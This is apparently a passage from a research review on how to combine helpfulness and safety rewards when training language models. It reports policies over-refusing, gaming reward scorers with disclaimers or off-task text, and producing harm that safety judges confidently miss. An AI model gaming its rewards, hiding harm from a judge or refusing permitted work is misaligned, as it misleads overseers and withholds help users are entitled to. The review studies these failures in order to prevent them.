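Wang and colleagues derive the rule from a definition of success. They call a reply good on one property if people would prefer it to a reference reply, and they want the policy to produce replies that are good on every property at once. If the verdicts on helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given prompt and reply, the right reward is

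log σ(h − h_ref) + log σ(s − s_ref)

where h_ref and s_ref are the reference reply's scores on the same prompt. Subtracting them also removes the unknown constant C(x).

Two replies illustrate the difference. One has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each property. The other, much like a refusal, has a 45% chance on one property and a 99% chance on the other. Adding the raw scores gives both replies the same total. With the KL penalty's weight set to 1, the new rule makes training favour the balanced reply by a factor of about 1.8.

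Wang and colleagues trained separate helpfulness and harmlessness scorers from a 220-million-parameter model, using Anthropic's comparison data. They then trained policies with PPO, starting from a small version of Google's PaLM 2. In a separate test, they selected the best of up to 191 sampled replies instead of training a policy. A reply counted as a win only if a larger scorer, not used to compute rewards, rated it above the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

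The transformed reward produced more wins in both settings, even against the best of nine weights for the raw sum. Policies trained on the raw sum usually lost on one of the two properties, and they got worse as they moved far from the starting model. Selection involves much less optimisation than training, which leaves less room for reward hacking, so the improvement under selection suggests that the combination rule itself was better. But the larger scorer had learned from the same preference data as the scorers in the reward, so the three may share some errors.

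In a related experiment with the harmlessness reward alone, training on the raw score led the policy to tell users to consult a doctor, a lawyer or another professional, much like the therapy advice that Bai and colleagues saw. The transformation made these replies much less common. The training with both scores used only prompts from the helpfulness dataset, so it offers little evidence about deliberate requests for harm.

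The result depends heavily on the choice of reference. In the single-property experiment, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference for harmlessness. If developers did the same in the wasps example, s_ref would be 4.0 and the refusal would win, −1.17 to −3.18, because a useful answer that is less safe than a refusal would count as a failure. For the joint reward, Wang and colleagues instead based the references on typical replies from the starting model. This took the extra work of sampling 64 replies per prompt to train models that predict the reference scores. Using zero as the reference for every prompt would be simpler, but it did worse than the raw reward when they tried it on helpfulness alone.

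### Rewards with diminishing returns

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, reach a similar rule from economics. Economists often assume that each extra unit of a good is worth less to someone who already has plenty of it. The researchers apply this idea to harmlessness and leave the helpfulness score unchanged. With the settings they chose, the reward is

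h + log(s + 1) if s is above 0  
h + 2s if s is 0 or below

This ranks the invented examples correctly, with scores of 2.69 for the useful answer, 2.11 for the refusal and 1.00 for the harmful instructions.

They trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, with separate helpfulness and harmlessness scorers. Training on the raw sum of the two scores produced some very poor replies to ordinary questions. When asked for hot dog toppings other than ketchup and mustard, the policy replied with pleasantries, a smiley face, and a statement that it was not a doctor and could not diagnose medical conditions. The researchers think the disclaimers inflated the harmlessness score, while the smileys and stock phrases inflated the helpfulness score. So the policy was exploiting errors in the scores as well as their scale.

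A larger model judged the transformed policy against the raw-sum policy. Leaving out ties, the transformed policy won 75% of the comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. More than half of the harmlessness comparisons were ties.

The researchers also removed each part of the transformation in turn. Without the diminishing returns, the policy still won 65% on harmlessness, and its helpfulness win rate rose slightly to 60%. Without the doubled penalty for low scores, it won only 7% on helpfulness, because it had begun to dodge many questions. These results are hard to reconcile with the explanation above, that flattening high scores stops refusals from winning. The penalty seems to have mattered more, and it isn't obvious why removing a penalty on *harmful* replies should make a policy more evasive.

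The method also uses the same zero point for every prompt, a shortcut that failed for Wang and colleagues. It may have worked here because this scorer's constants varied little between prompts, or because the zero point matters less for harmlessness than for helpfulness. Neither paper tests these explanations.

### How GRPO can change the balance

GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages each reply. This doesn't solve the problem of scale when developers add the scores together first, as they usually do, because the larger score already dominates the total.

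Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, work out by how much. For large groups, the correlation between score i and the advantage is

(σᵢ² + covᵢ) / (σ × σᵢ)

where σᵢ is that score's standard deviation, σ is the standard deviation of the total, and covᵢ is the score's covariance with the other scores. With spreads of 1 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness, and no relation between them, the correlations are 0.32 and 0.95. If the two scores tend to move in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.5, the figure for helpfulness becomes −0.19. In that group, training would on balance encourage the *less* helpful replies, even though the reward includes helpfulness with a positive sign.

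Ichihara and colleagues saw a version of this when they trained Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into easy Japanese. One reward measured accuracy and another, more variable one measured readability. Readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60, because the model had started to write English, which contains no difficult Japanese words. One such output scored 0.99 for readability. In a similar experiment with Chinese, the share of outputs that weren't in Chinese rose from 14.7% before training to 68.7% after.

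Their method, MO-GRPO, normalises each score within the group before adding the scores together, which cut the share of non-Chinese outputs to 5.6%. Ordinary GRPO with a simple fix, a large penalty for writing in another language, cut the share to 1.2%, and a judge rated the two methods' translations almost equally. The imbalance was harmful mostly because the model could also exploit the dominant score. A refusal works in much the same way as the English text, since it earns a top score on one measure by abandoning the task.

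Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) arrive at almost the same method in *GDPO*, starting from a different problem. If two replies each earn 0 or 1 on two rewards, GRPO gives them advantages of about −0.71 and 0.71 whether their totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. A reply that succeeds on both rewards is therefore reinforced no more than one that succeeds on a single reward. Normalising each reward separately doubles the advantages when the totals are 0 and 2. GDPO then normalises again over the whole batch to keep the numbers stable. When the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call software tools, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted outputs was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO.

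Neither paper tests helpfulness against harmlessness, and applying the method to them unchanged would probably cause problems. In a group containing only the answer and the refusal about wasps, each reply scores higher on one reward, and normalisation makes the two leads equal. Each reply's normalised scores then sum to zero, so the policy learns nothing. Ichihara and colleagues found something similar when they paired a reward model that favours long replies with a reward for keeping to a set length. MO-GRPO left both scores almost unchanged. They consider this the right outcome for that test, but warn that equal weighting can be wrong when one aim, such as safety, should take priority over another.

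Normalising can also magnify trivial differences. On a harmless prompt, every reply in the group may be safe, with harmlessness scores that differ by a hundredth of a point. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges those differences, and the blandest reply may then get as much credit for safety as the best one gets for helpfulness. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) shows mathematically that in ordinary GRPO, when the main reward is the same across a group, even a tiny secondary reward produces advantages of normal size, whatever its weight. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), training collapsed alongside this effect at every weight tested over a tenfold range.

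Changing the weights may not help either if one reward is much easier to earn. Liu and colleagues trained models to solve mathematics problems correctly within a length limit. The policy earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its accuracy dropped. For a 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often its solutions ran over the limit. Giving the length reward only for correct solutions worked better. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on a set of competition problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong solutions rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

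For most assistants, the harmlessness reward is probably easier to get than the helpfulness reward, because a stock refusal is simple to learn. One fix would be to reward harmlessness only when the reply is also helpful. That makes sense for a harmless question about wasps, but it would also remove the reward for correctly refusing to help poison a dog, so developers would need to know which prompts should be refused.

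Another option is to keep safety out of the sum. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents for caregiving conversations, ranks the replies on each performance measure and adds the ranks. However, it gives any conversation with a safety violation a fixed negative advantage. High scores on other measures therefore can't offset a violation, and a safe conversation gains nothing from being even safer. This approach depends on identifying violations reliably. *CorrGRPO* (2026), which introduces a later normalisation method, notes that normalising does not correct biased or misspecified rewards.

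### Fitting the weights to the right ranking

Instead of looking for a natural scale, developers can decide which reply should win and fit the weights to that decision. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, did this at OpenAI. They started with a reward model trained only on helpfulness data. They then had a language model estimate the probability that simple statements about each reply were true, for example that it contains an apology, refuses the request or judges the user. The total reward is

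total = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

where each φ is one of these probabilities, or a combination of several, and each w is a fitted weight.

A written policy sorts prompts into those the model should answer, those it should refuse briefly, and those, such as requests about self-harm, that call for a gentler refusal. For each prompt the researchers generated four replies of known quality, from ideal to unacceptable. They then chose the weights that minimised this loss over pairs of replies:

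loss = max(0, 1 + total of the worse reply − total of the better reply)

The loss reaches zero only when the better reply leads by at least one point. If the total were the raw sum from the wasps example, the loss would be 1 + 4.5 − 3.0 = 2.5, and fitting would change the weights to reduce it. Because the helpfulness score is part of the total, the fitted weights account for its scale. The researchers could also count ranking errors on held-out replies before training any policy.

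The researchers trained policies with PPO and compared them with two others, one trained only for helpfulness and one whose reward model had also learned from human safety comparisons. Members of the research team judged the replies without seeing which policy had produced each one.

| Policy | Replies without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
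| Human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns. The policy trained with rule-based rewards avoided most of the over-refusal that came with the human data, but it was somewhat less safe. Its F1 lead over the helpfulness-only policy is small compared with the margin of error. The difference in safety was clearer on a larger set of unsafe prompts from real conversations, where Llama Guard 2, an outside classifier, passed 95.2% of the rule-based policy's replies and 85.7% of the helpfulness-only policy's.

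Fitting the weights seems to have reduced over-refusal. When Mu and colleagues instead set them by hand, with evenly spaced values from the ideal reply down to the unacceptable one, the policies generally refused safe requests more often, although they could also be safer. The method needs a capable grader. The largest grader classified 93.6% of the statements correctly and the smallest 43.8%, and policies trained with smaller graders over-refused more. Developers also have to sort the prompts and write rules that cover everything they care about.

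### When the helpfulness scorer favours the refusal

Suppose the helpfulness scorer gives the wasps answer 0.5 and the refusal 2.0. The refusal then scores higher on both helpfulness and harmlessness, so it gets the higher combined reward under any positive weights, even if the scores are first transformed in a way that keeps each scorer's ranking. This is a scoring error, and developers have to correct the scorer or add a signal that overrules it.

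A small amount of unbalanced safety data can cause a reward model to overrate refusals. The first reward model that Mu and colleagues trained with human safety data gave refusals of safe requests almost the same average score as helpful answers. The policy trained with that reward model refused every safe request in their evaluation.

The policy refused everything because the comparisons included too few refusals as bad examples. For requests that the model should answer, only a third of the data included a refusal as a bad example. Across the safety data, refusals appeared as good examples three times as often as they appeared as bad ones. Safety comparisons made up just 1% of the reward model's training data, but that was enough to cause the problem. The researchers replaced one flawed reply to each safe request with a refusal from a list of about 50, and the next policy no longer refused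 everything. That policy, listed as "human safety data" in the table, still refused some safe requests. In a test with smaller policies, adding the rule-based rewards to this corrected reward model cut over-refusal by 16 percentage points, because the rules directly penalise refusals of safe requests.

The problem is subtler when the best reply lies between a refusal and a full answer. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng and colleagues compared five styles of reply: a direct refusal, a refusal with reasons, a redirection to a safer topic, partial compliance and full compliance. Each participant read eight queries, each with an innocent or malicious motive to adopt, and rated replies that GPT-4o had written in advance. Half the motives were malicious. People liked full compliance best, even when their assigned motive was malicious. Of the four kinds of refusal, they liked partial compliance best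 and direct refusals least.

The researchers then had five widely used reward models and a GPT-4o judge score all five styles. They used 45 queries that look harmless and 440 that sound harmful, and presented each with no motive, an innocent motive or a malicious one. Raw scores weren't comparable across scorers, so they standardised them within each scorer. Partial compliance often scored lowest among the refusal styles, whatever the motive. When the motive was malicious, several scorers gave direct refusal the highest score.

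Ranking a refusal first isn't necessarily a mistake. A direct refusal may well be the best reply to a user who announces a harmful purpose, and people's liking for an answer doesn't make it safe. Most scorers also didn't reward refusals everywhere. They favoured compliance on the harmless-looking queries until the prompt revealed a malicious motive, and two of them ranked full compliance first on the harmful-sounding queries regardless of the motive.

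The low rank of partial compliance is harder to interpret. Zheng and colleagues define it as a reply that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete, and that never admits to holding anything back. Developers want to avoid such evasive answers, so the low rank may be appropriate. A reply that openly explains what it will and won't cover might score better, but the study didn't include that as a separate style.

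The reward models in the study also rate overall quality with a single score. Zheng and colleagues suggest that such preferences partly explain why language models rarely give partial answers. If so, a policy trained on such a reward model would tend to replace partial answers to borderline requests with flat refusals, even if the harmlessness score were perfectly scaled. Developers can check for this before training by comparing the full reward for partial answers and refusals to the same prompts, much as Mu and colleagues checked their rankings.

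## What does a policy learn from a safety threshold?

With a safety threshold, a reply that fails on safety gets a low reward, and a reply that passes gets its helpfulness score. Because this method never adds the two scores, developers don't have to weigh one against the other, and a refusal can't get a high reward just by being extremely safe. But a reply also gains nothing from being safer than the threshold requires, so a harmful reply that passes gets the same reward as a harmless one that is equally helpful.

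### Meta's rule for Llama 2

Meta published its gate in 2023 with the Llama 2 chat models. Its two scorers each gave a reply a number between 0 and 1. The developers had also tagged the prompts that might draw unsafe replies. The rule was:

R = s if the prompt is tagged, or if s is below 0.15  
R = h otherwise

training reward = whiten(logit(R)) − β × KL

The logit, log(R / (1 − R)), stretches out scores near 0 and 1. Whitening then gives the results a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Meta found that this made training more stable and kept the reward in proportion to the KL penalty.

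Four invented replies show what the rule encourages:

| Reply | s | h | R if tagged | R if untagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky answer | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Same answer, slightly toned down | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| Careful answer | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Refusal | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.05 |

On tagged prompts, helpfulness never counts, so the refusal wins. The logit widens its lead. Going from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 1.65 to the logit, as much as going from 0.50 to 0.84. (The log-sigmoid reward does the opposite and flattens differences at the safe end.)

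On untagged prompts, the toned-down answer scores highest because its extra 0.02 of safety clears the threshold, raising the logit from −1.82 to 2.20. Raising safety further to 0.95 would add no reward, and here it would reduce helpfulness. The refusal scores lower than the risky answer that failed the gate, because a failing reply can still score up to 0.15 while a safe but useless one can score less. The tiered penalties in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* mostly prevent this ordering. There, an unsafe reply scores at most −10, and a refusal scores below −10 only if its helpfulness score does.

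Much therefore depends on the tags, which add a second sharp division, this time between prompts. Meta reported that its threshold of 0.15 had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55 on its safety test set, meaning that 89% of the replies it flagged were unsafe and that it missed 45% of the unsafe replies.

The test set came from the same collection as Meta's safety comparisons. In 18% of those pairs one reply was unsafe, and in 35% both were, so 44% of all replies were unsafe. If the test set had the same mix, about 27% of the replies that passed the threshold were unsafe. That is high, but annotators had written many of these prompts to provoke the model, and developers would tag most such prompts in training. On tagged prompts, the safety score still affects the reward above 0.15, so an unsafe reply at 0.30 earns less than a safe one at 0.90. Unsafe replies that pass the threshold therefore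 matter most on risky prompts that nobody tagged.

An unsafe reply can pass because the threshold is too low or because the score is wrong. A score of 0.30 may correctly indicate that a reply is probably unsafe and still be above the threshold. This is a specification failure, and a higher threshold would fix it but flag more safe replies. An unsafe reply that scores 0.95 is a scoring error, and no reasonable threshold would stop it.

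Sorting prompts has similar problems. The "controversial" label in the Qwen team's classifier can count as either safe or unsafe. The team measured accuracy on prompts with F1, which combines precision and recall. With controversial prompts counted as unsafe, the 4-billion-parameter classifier scored 90.8 on the Aegis dataset and 68.3 on one from OpenAI. With those prompts counted as safe, it scored 76.3 and 80.7. The line between safe and unsafe differs between the datasets. Under Meta's rule, the placement of that line would determine whether the policy is rewarded for refusing a borderline prompt or for answering it helpfully.

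Meta checked for reward hacking by comparing its reward scores with human ratings and with a more general reward model trained on public data, and it reported no divergence. The developers thought their repeated updates might have helped, since they kept collecting comparisons of the newest policy's replies. For most of the project they also fine-tuned the policy on the best of several sampled replies, adding PPO only later. An overall comparison could still miss a small number of harmful replies that passed the gate. Llama 2 documents the incentive, but there is no evidence that the policy learned to exploit it.

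### Would a policy stop just past the threshold?

The table suggests that a policy should make its answers just safe enough, assuming that helpfulness keeps rising as safety falls towards the threshold. That may be true when someone asks for dangerous details, but a question about tax has no such trade-off, and the best answer is already well above the threshold.

*Zero Collapse* (2026) analyses a payoff of this shape in auctions. A bid below the winning level earns nothing, while a winning bid earns the item's value minus the bid. The best bid is barely high enough to win, and learning moves the bidder towards it. If an update then lowers the bids too far, nearly all of them lose, and the bidder rarely sees a result that could guide it back. Meta's rule makes recovery easier, because the reward below 0.15 is the safety score itself, which still rises as replies become safer.

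A language model also has less control over its safety score than a bidder has over a bid. Suppose the toned-down answer usually scores 0.16, which passes and earns a reward of 2.20, but sometimes scores 0.14, which fails and earns −1.82. If the careful answer reliably earns 1.39, the toned-down answer earns more on average only if it passes more than about 80% of the time. A policy trained with an unpredictable scorer should therefore learn to stay some distance above the threshold.

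The closest experimental evidence comes from outside safety. In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models on tasks such as locating objects in images. They point out that training that counts only whether an output clears a threshold gives no incentive to improve the output further. The resulting policy can do well at that threshold and still do poorly at higher ones. But those tasks have no second score like helpfulness, which might pull outputs back towards the threshold.

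A trained policy whose safety scores cluster just above the threshold would be direct evidence about safety. The safety experiments described below measured other things, so this part of the argument is still mostly theoretical.

### Measuring the harm that a judge passes

Lee and colleagues studied the related risk that training shifts a policy's harmful replies to ones the judge misses. Their judge, Jev, gives a probability p that a reply is harmful, and its confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p. Some systems accept only confident verdicts and send the rest to a stronger judge. The researchers set the confidence cutoff at 0.93, the lowest value at which Jev's confident verdicts were at least 95% accurate on 100 calibration examples. A harmful reply with p below 0.07, which they call a confident miss, would therefore pass with no further check.

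Before any training, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 replies that people had labelled harmful, or 11.2%. It never confidently flagged a harmless one. Raising the cutoff to 0.99 reduced the misses to 1.9%, but 63% of all replies would then have needed the stronger judge, up from 19.4%. Switching judges would not have helped much. At the same referral rate, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard missed 10.9% and 12.4%, and each also missed about half of the replies that Jev missed.

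To follow these misses through training, the researchers used two measures:

share = harmful replies that Jev confidently passes / all harmful replies  
amount = harmful replies that Jev confidently passes / all replies to harmful prompts

Two models that supplied no reward served as reference judges. Qwen3Guard, the main judge, labeled which replies were harmful, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b checked the results.

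The two measures can move in opposite directions. In the main run with Llama-3.1-8B, about 103 of every 1,000 replies to harmful prompts were harmful during the first 50 steps, and Jev confidently passed 15 of them. In steps 150 to 299, about 30 were harmful and Jev confidently passed 5. The amount of missed harm fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of all replies to these prompts, while its share of the harmful replies rose from 14% to 18%. Lee and colleagues call this concentration, where both detected and missed harm decrease, but detected harm decreases faster. They call it escape when the amount of missed harm rises by a statistically significant margin.

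This distinction matters a good deal in practice. A developer who tracked only the share would have taken the main run for a failure.

The table gives the results for Llama, with two runs for each reward. HarmBench is a set of harmful requests, and the last column shows the share that got a harmful reply at the end of training. That share was 28.7% before training.

| Reward on harmful prompts | Amount passed, steps 0–49 | Amount passed, steps 150–299 | HarmBench |
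|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability | 1.48%, 1.74% | 0.54%, 1.30% | 4.0%, 15.3% |
| Same, with a helpfulness term on other prompts | 1.25%, 1.43% | 0.47%, 0.47% | 1.7%, 3.3% |
| Jev's verdict, yes or no | 2.41%, 2.00% | 3.93%, 3.74% | 16.3%, 16.7% |
| WildGuard's probability | 0.27%, 0.16% | 0.21%, 0.21% | 4.0%, 6.3% |

The researchers trained policies with Jev's probability as the reward in 11 runs, including those with Qwen2.5-7B and those with a helpfulness term. The amount of harm that Jev missed fell in all 11 runs, significantly in seven, and the second reference judge also found a decrease in 10. So the policies did not learn to hide harm from Jev under this reward. However, they reduced the harm that Jev missed more slowly than the harm it caught, so missed harm made up a larger share of the remaining harm in most runs.

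In all of these runs, a reply to a harmful prompt earned only its safety reward. The helpfulness term applied only to other prompts, where the researchers combined it with the penalty for refusing. The term didn't increase the harm that passed, and Llama's answers to ordinary prompts improved. Those answers were shorter than before training, so the judge can't have preferred them for being longer. But the two rewards never conflicted on a harmful prompt, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen under a gate like Meta's.

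### What changed with a yes-or-no reward

In two of the Llama runs, Lee and colleagues kept Jev as the judge but converted its probability, p, into a binary reward. A reply earned 1 if p was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The amount of harm that Jev confidently passed then rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. These were the only runs to meet the criterion for escape under the main reference judge. HarmBench would not have revealed the problem, since attack success fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%.

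The harm that increased was in replies with a p below 0.07, far on the safe side of the cutoff. A policy settling just past the cutoff wouldn't explain this increase, because its replies would have a p of about 0.4, and the measure doesn't count those.

A better explanation may lie in how GRPO uses the rewards. In an invented group of eight replies to a harmful prompt, seven are refusals with a p of 0.01, and one is a harmful reply that Jev misses, with a p of 0.05. Under the probability reward, they earn 0.99 and 0.95. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's small standard deviation, so the harmful reply gets an advantage of about −2.5, and training strongly discourages it. Under the yes-or-no reward, all eight earn 1, so the policy learns nothing from the group.

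Suppose that Jev flags one other harmful reply in the group. Under the yes-or-no reward, that reply gets about −2.5 and the other seven get about 0.35 each, so training encourages the missed reply as much as the refusals. Jev's slight uncertainty about the missed reply would have been useful, but the cutoff discards it. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

Under the yes-or-no reward, 92% of Llama's groups for harmful prompts had eight identical rewards and so carried no signal, compared with 70% to 75% under the probability reward. In groups that did carry a signal early in training, the rewards' standard deviation was about 0.41 under the yes-or-no reward and 0.06 under the probability reward. The policy therefore learned from fewer groups under the yes-or-no reward, but the raw differences within them were much larger.

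Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, give a formula for this. If each reply to a prompt is safe with probability q, a group of G replies contains both safe and unsafe ones with probability

1 − q^G − (1 − q)^G

If each reply independently has probability q of passing the safety threshold, the chance that a group of eight contains both passing and failing replies is 99% when q is 0.5, but only 8% when q is 0.99 or 0.01. When all eight get the same verdict, the policy gets no signal about which replies are safer. This does little harm at 0.99 if the verdicts are right, but at 0.01 the policy almost never samples a safe reply to learn from. When Chen and colleagues trained reasoning models with yes-or-no safety rewards, half of the groups of eight were entirely unsafe.

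Those groups can still change the policy because some versions of GRPO add a bonus for variety. With no reward to guide it, this bonus spreads probability over whatever the policy already writes. Chen and colleagues found that unsafe replies to difficult prompts remained common and grew more varied.

The results from Lee and colleagues call for some caution, partly because they tested Jev's yes-or-no reward in only two runs, both on Llama. In a similar setup with yes-or-no verdicts from GPT-4o mini, the amount rose in both Llama runs and fell in both Qwen runs, but none of these changes was significant. When they later split the prompts by topic, the rise under Jev's yes-or-no reward was significant only for health prompts, and the second reference judge found no significant change there. Results also varied widely between checkpoints. In one of the probability runs, the HarmBench figure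 was 1.3% at step 200 and 15.3% at step 300, the latter almost as high as in the yes-or-no runs.

### How much of the passed harm was real?

All these amounts depend on the reference judge, Qwen3Guard, which can also be wrong. Two people therefore labelled 200 replies from the end of two Llama runs trained on Jev's probability. The sample included 60 replies that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard had labelled unsafe or controversial. The final human label was harmful for 13.3% of these 60, and for 11.1% of the 18 that Qwen3Guard had labelled unsafe, the category used for the figures above. Qwen3Guard's labels therefore overstated the number of harmful replies that Jev confidently passed by a factor of seven to nine.

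Even the human labels are uncertain. The two annotators agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance, and they never both called the same confident miss harmful. People would probably disagree about whether many of these replies are harmful.

The audit didn't cover the yes-or-no runs, and it sampled only the last 50 steps, so it can't confirm that passed harm rose. If Qwen3Guard overstated the misses by the same factor in those runs, the rise of 1.5 to 1.7 points would be about 0.2 points of harm that people would recognise. Yes-or-no rewards still look worse than probabilities in this comparison, but the difference in actual harm may be small.

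A stronger judge might not have found the remaining cases. Human reviewers' final labels classed 10 of the confidently passed replies as harmful. GPT-4o mini flagged none of the 10, and two much newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both flagged the same one. In normal use, the system wouldn't send these replies to a stronger judge at all, because it refers only uncertain ones. Among the uncertain replies, GPT-4o mini flagged 7 of the 9 harmful ones but also 58% of the harmless ones. When the researchers used its verdicts in training, Llama refused more borderline requests and was not clearly safer.

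A probability reward doesn't guarantee a good result either. With WildGuard as the judge, the amount barely changed when measured with the main reference judge, but measurements with gpt-oss showed the rise described earlier, in replies that open with a refusal and then comply. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such late replies unsafe. The share that WildGuard confidently passed, as measured with gpt-oss, rose from about 10% to 66% in one run and from 9% to 59% in the other. If WildGuard is confidently wrong about a type of reply, its probability is wrong too, so a finer scale doesn't help.

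### Hard cutoffs and graded penalties

A graded reward keeps rising as responses become safer, which may push the policy towards refusing. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on harmful prompts, safe prompts that sound alarming, and mathematics problems. They compared two forms of safety reward from a guard model, its raw graded output and its final yes-or-no label. A separate language model scored whether the policy had answered the safe prompts.

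They trained policies with a standard method, DAPO, which is a variant of GRPO, and with their own method, RECAP. RECAP adds examples that begin with flawed reasoning, which the policy has to correct to earn the reward.

| Method | Safety reward | Safe on jailbreak prompts | Safe after inserted flawed reasoning | Helpful on safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | Graded | 72.9% | 79.2% | 78.0% |
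| DAPO | Yes or no | 72.9% | 84.7% | 89.2% |
| RECAP | Graded | 88.8% | 98.7% | 91.9% |
| RECAP | Yes or no | 82.2% | 96.5% | 95.2% |

With RECAP, graded rewards substantially improved safety, especially against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Peng and colleagues conclude this about graded rewards in general, but with DAPO the graded reward brought no gain on these jailbreak prompts and did worse when the researchers inserted flawed reasoning. The policy trained with the yes-or-no reward was more helpful on safe prompts, by 11 points with DAPO and 3 with RECAP.

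The runs by Lee and colleagues show the same pattern on one benchmark. With the yes-or-no reward, Llama refused 4.8% and 2.8% of the safe prompts in XSTest, compared with 6.0% and 7.2% with the probability reward. On a harder set of borderline prompts, the order differed between runs. The pattern is probably because a careful answer gets the full safety score once it passes a cutoff, while a refusal still scores higher under a graded reward. Removing the reward for extra safety can therefore reduce over-refusal, but it also removes the incentive to reduce any harm remaining in answers that already pass.

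Another weakness of graded scores is that they can differ between equally good replies. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) shows that many popular reward models have this problem and that it can lead to bad policies. The proposed fix is to run the reward model repeatedly with random parts switched off and use the results to group scores into a few levels. Policies trained on these levels showed less reward hacking than those trained on the original scores.

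The grouping method differs from the cut at 0.5 applied to Jev's probabilities, although the findings on the two seem to conflict. Small differences in Jev's probabilities apparently carried information about harm, and the cut discarded nearly all of it. The grouping method tries to discard only differences that the scorer can't reproduce. GRPO magnifies both kinds of difference, so it matters which ones are discarded.

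A hard cutoff works well when its check is exact. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) trained agents on tasks that limited what they were permitted to do, and a program could verify every violation. Agents that stayed within the limits kept their task reward, and agents that broke them lost a fixed amount. Under restricted permission, the trained policy completed the task safely in 91.7% of attempts, compared with 72.9% for the starting policy and 25.0% for a policy trained on the task reward alone. The program checked what the agent had done instead of estimating it, so no harmful reply could exploit a scoring error.

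*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, gives similar advice. A yes-or-no reward is fine if the task really is pass or fail and the policy already succeeds some of the time. Otherwise, a graded reward lets the policy learn from partial progress, provided that a higher reward means better performance on the real task. In one example, a search agent earned a graded reward based on how much its answer overlapped with the right one. This restored the missing signal, but the agent began to call its tools excessively and training collapsed.

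Judgements about harmful text are rarely as exact as a permission check, so developers often use a less strict rule. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* applied a threshold of 0.1 to a moderation tool's harm scores to give the policy more freedom to explore. The product reward that Yuan and colleagues describe has no cutoff, so a reply loses reward gradually as it becomes less safe.

Chen and colleagues used a single reward model that gave separate graded scores for safety, usefulness and honesty. On harmful prompts, only the safety score counted. On benign prompts, the reward was the lower of the safety score and the average of all three, so a safe but useless reply could not get the full reward. When they removed only this rule for benign prompts, over-refusal on XSTest rose from 1.2% to 7.8%.

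Chen and colleagues' other results suggest that the form of the reward is only part of the problem. Three existing methods for repairing missing signals in GRPO, including GDPO, did no better than ordinary GRPO on average safety error, which combines harmful replies with over-refusal. If all eight replies to a prompt are unsafe, rescaling their rewards doesn't give the policy an example of a safe one. Chen and colleagues instead gave the policy a written safe reply to imitate for each harmful prompt. In one comparison, this raised the share of safe replies to harmful prompts during training from 24% to 50%. Without the protections for benign prompts, it also raised over-refusal from 10.2% to 14.4%.

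For a learned safety judge, the most promising choice may be a reward with a few reliable levels, which would still discourage borderline harm somewhat without rewarding every slight increase in caution. Lee and colleagues tested only the two extremes, a full probability and a single cutoff, and left rewards with three or five levels for later work.

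## Why can picking the highest-rated answer defeat a safety filter?

Developers can also use a safety threshold without further training, through best-of-N selection with a filter. The system samples N replies to a prompt, discards those that a safety model scores too low, and returns the remaining reply with the highest helpfulness score. If no reply passes, it returns nothing. Drawing more samples can make the returned reply more likely to be unsafe, even though the language model doesn't change and so can't learn to get past the filter.

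*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) defines safety hacking as returning a reply that passes the learned filter but is actually unsafe. It starts with contamination, when the filter passes some unsafe replies. Amplification follows if the ranking picks those replies more often than chance would. If 2% of the passing replies are unsafe, a system that chooses among them at random will return an unsafe one 2% of the time, however many replies it samples. Choosing the highest-scoring reply can push that rate towards 100% if the best-scoring replies are unsafe, or towards zero if they are safe.

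On a harmful prompt, unsafe replies do what the user asked while many safe ones refuse, which gives the unsafe replies an advantage in helpfulness. As with Llama 2's gate, replies that pass the filter are ranked on helpfulness alone. If the filter mistakenly passes an unsafe reply, even a perfectly accurate helpfulness scorer might rank it first.

### How rare mistakes come to dominate

For a given prompt and any helpfulness score t, let a(t) be the chance that a single sampled reply is safe, passes the filter and scores above t. Let b(t) be the same chance for an unsafe reply. Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability of returning an unsafe reply is

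at least (1 − a(t))^N − (1 − a(t) − b(t))^N  
at most 1 − (1 − b(t))^N + (1 − a(t) − b(t))^N

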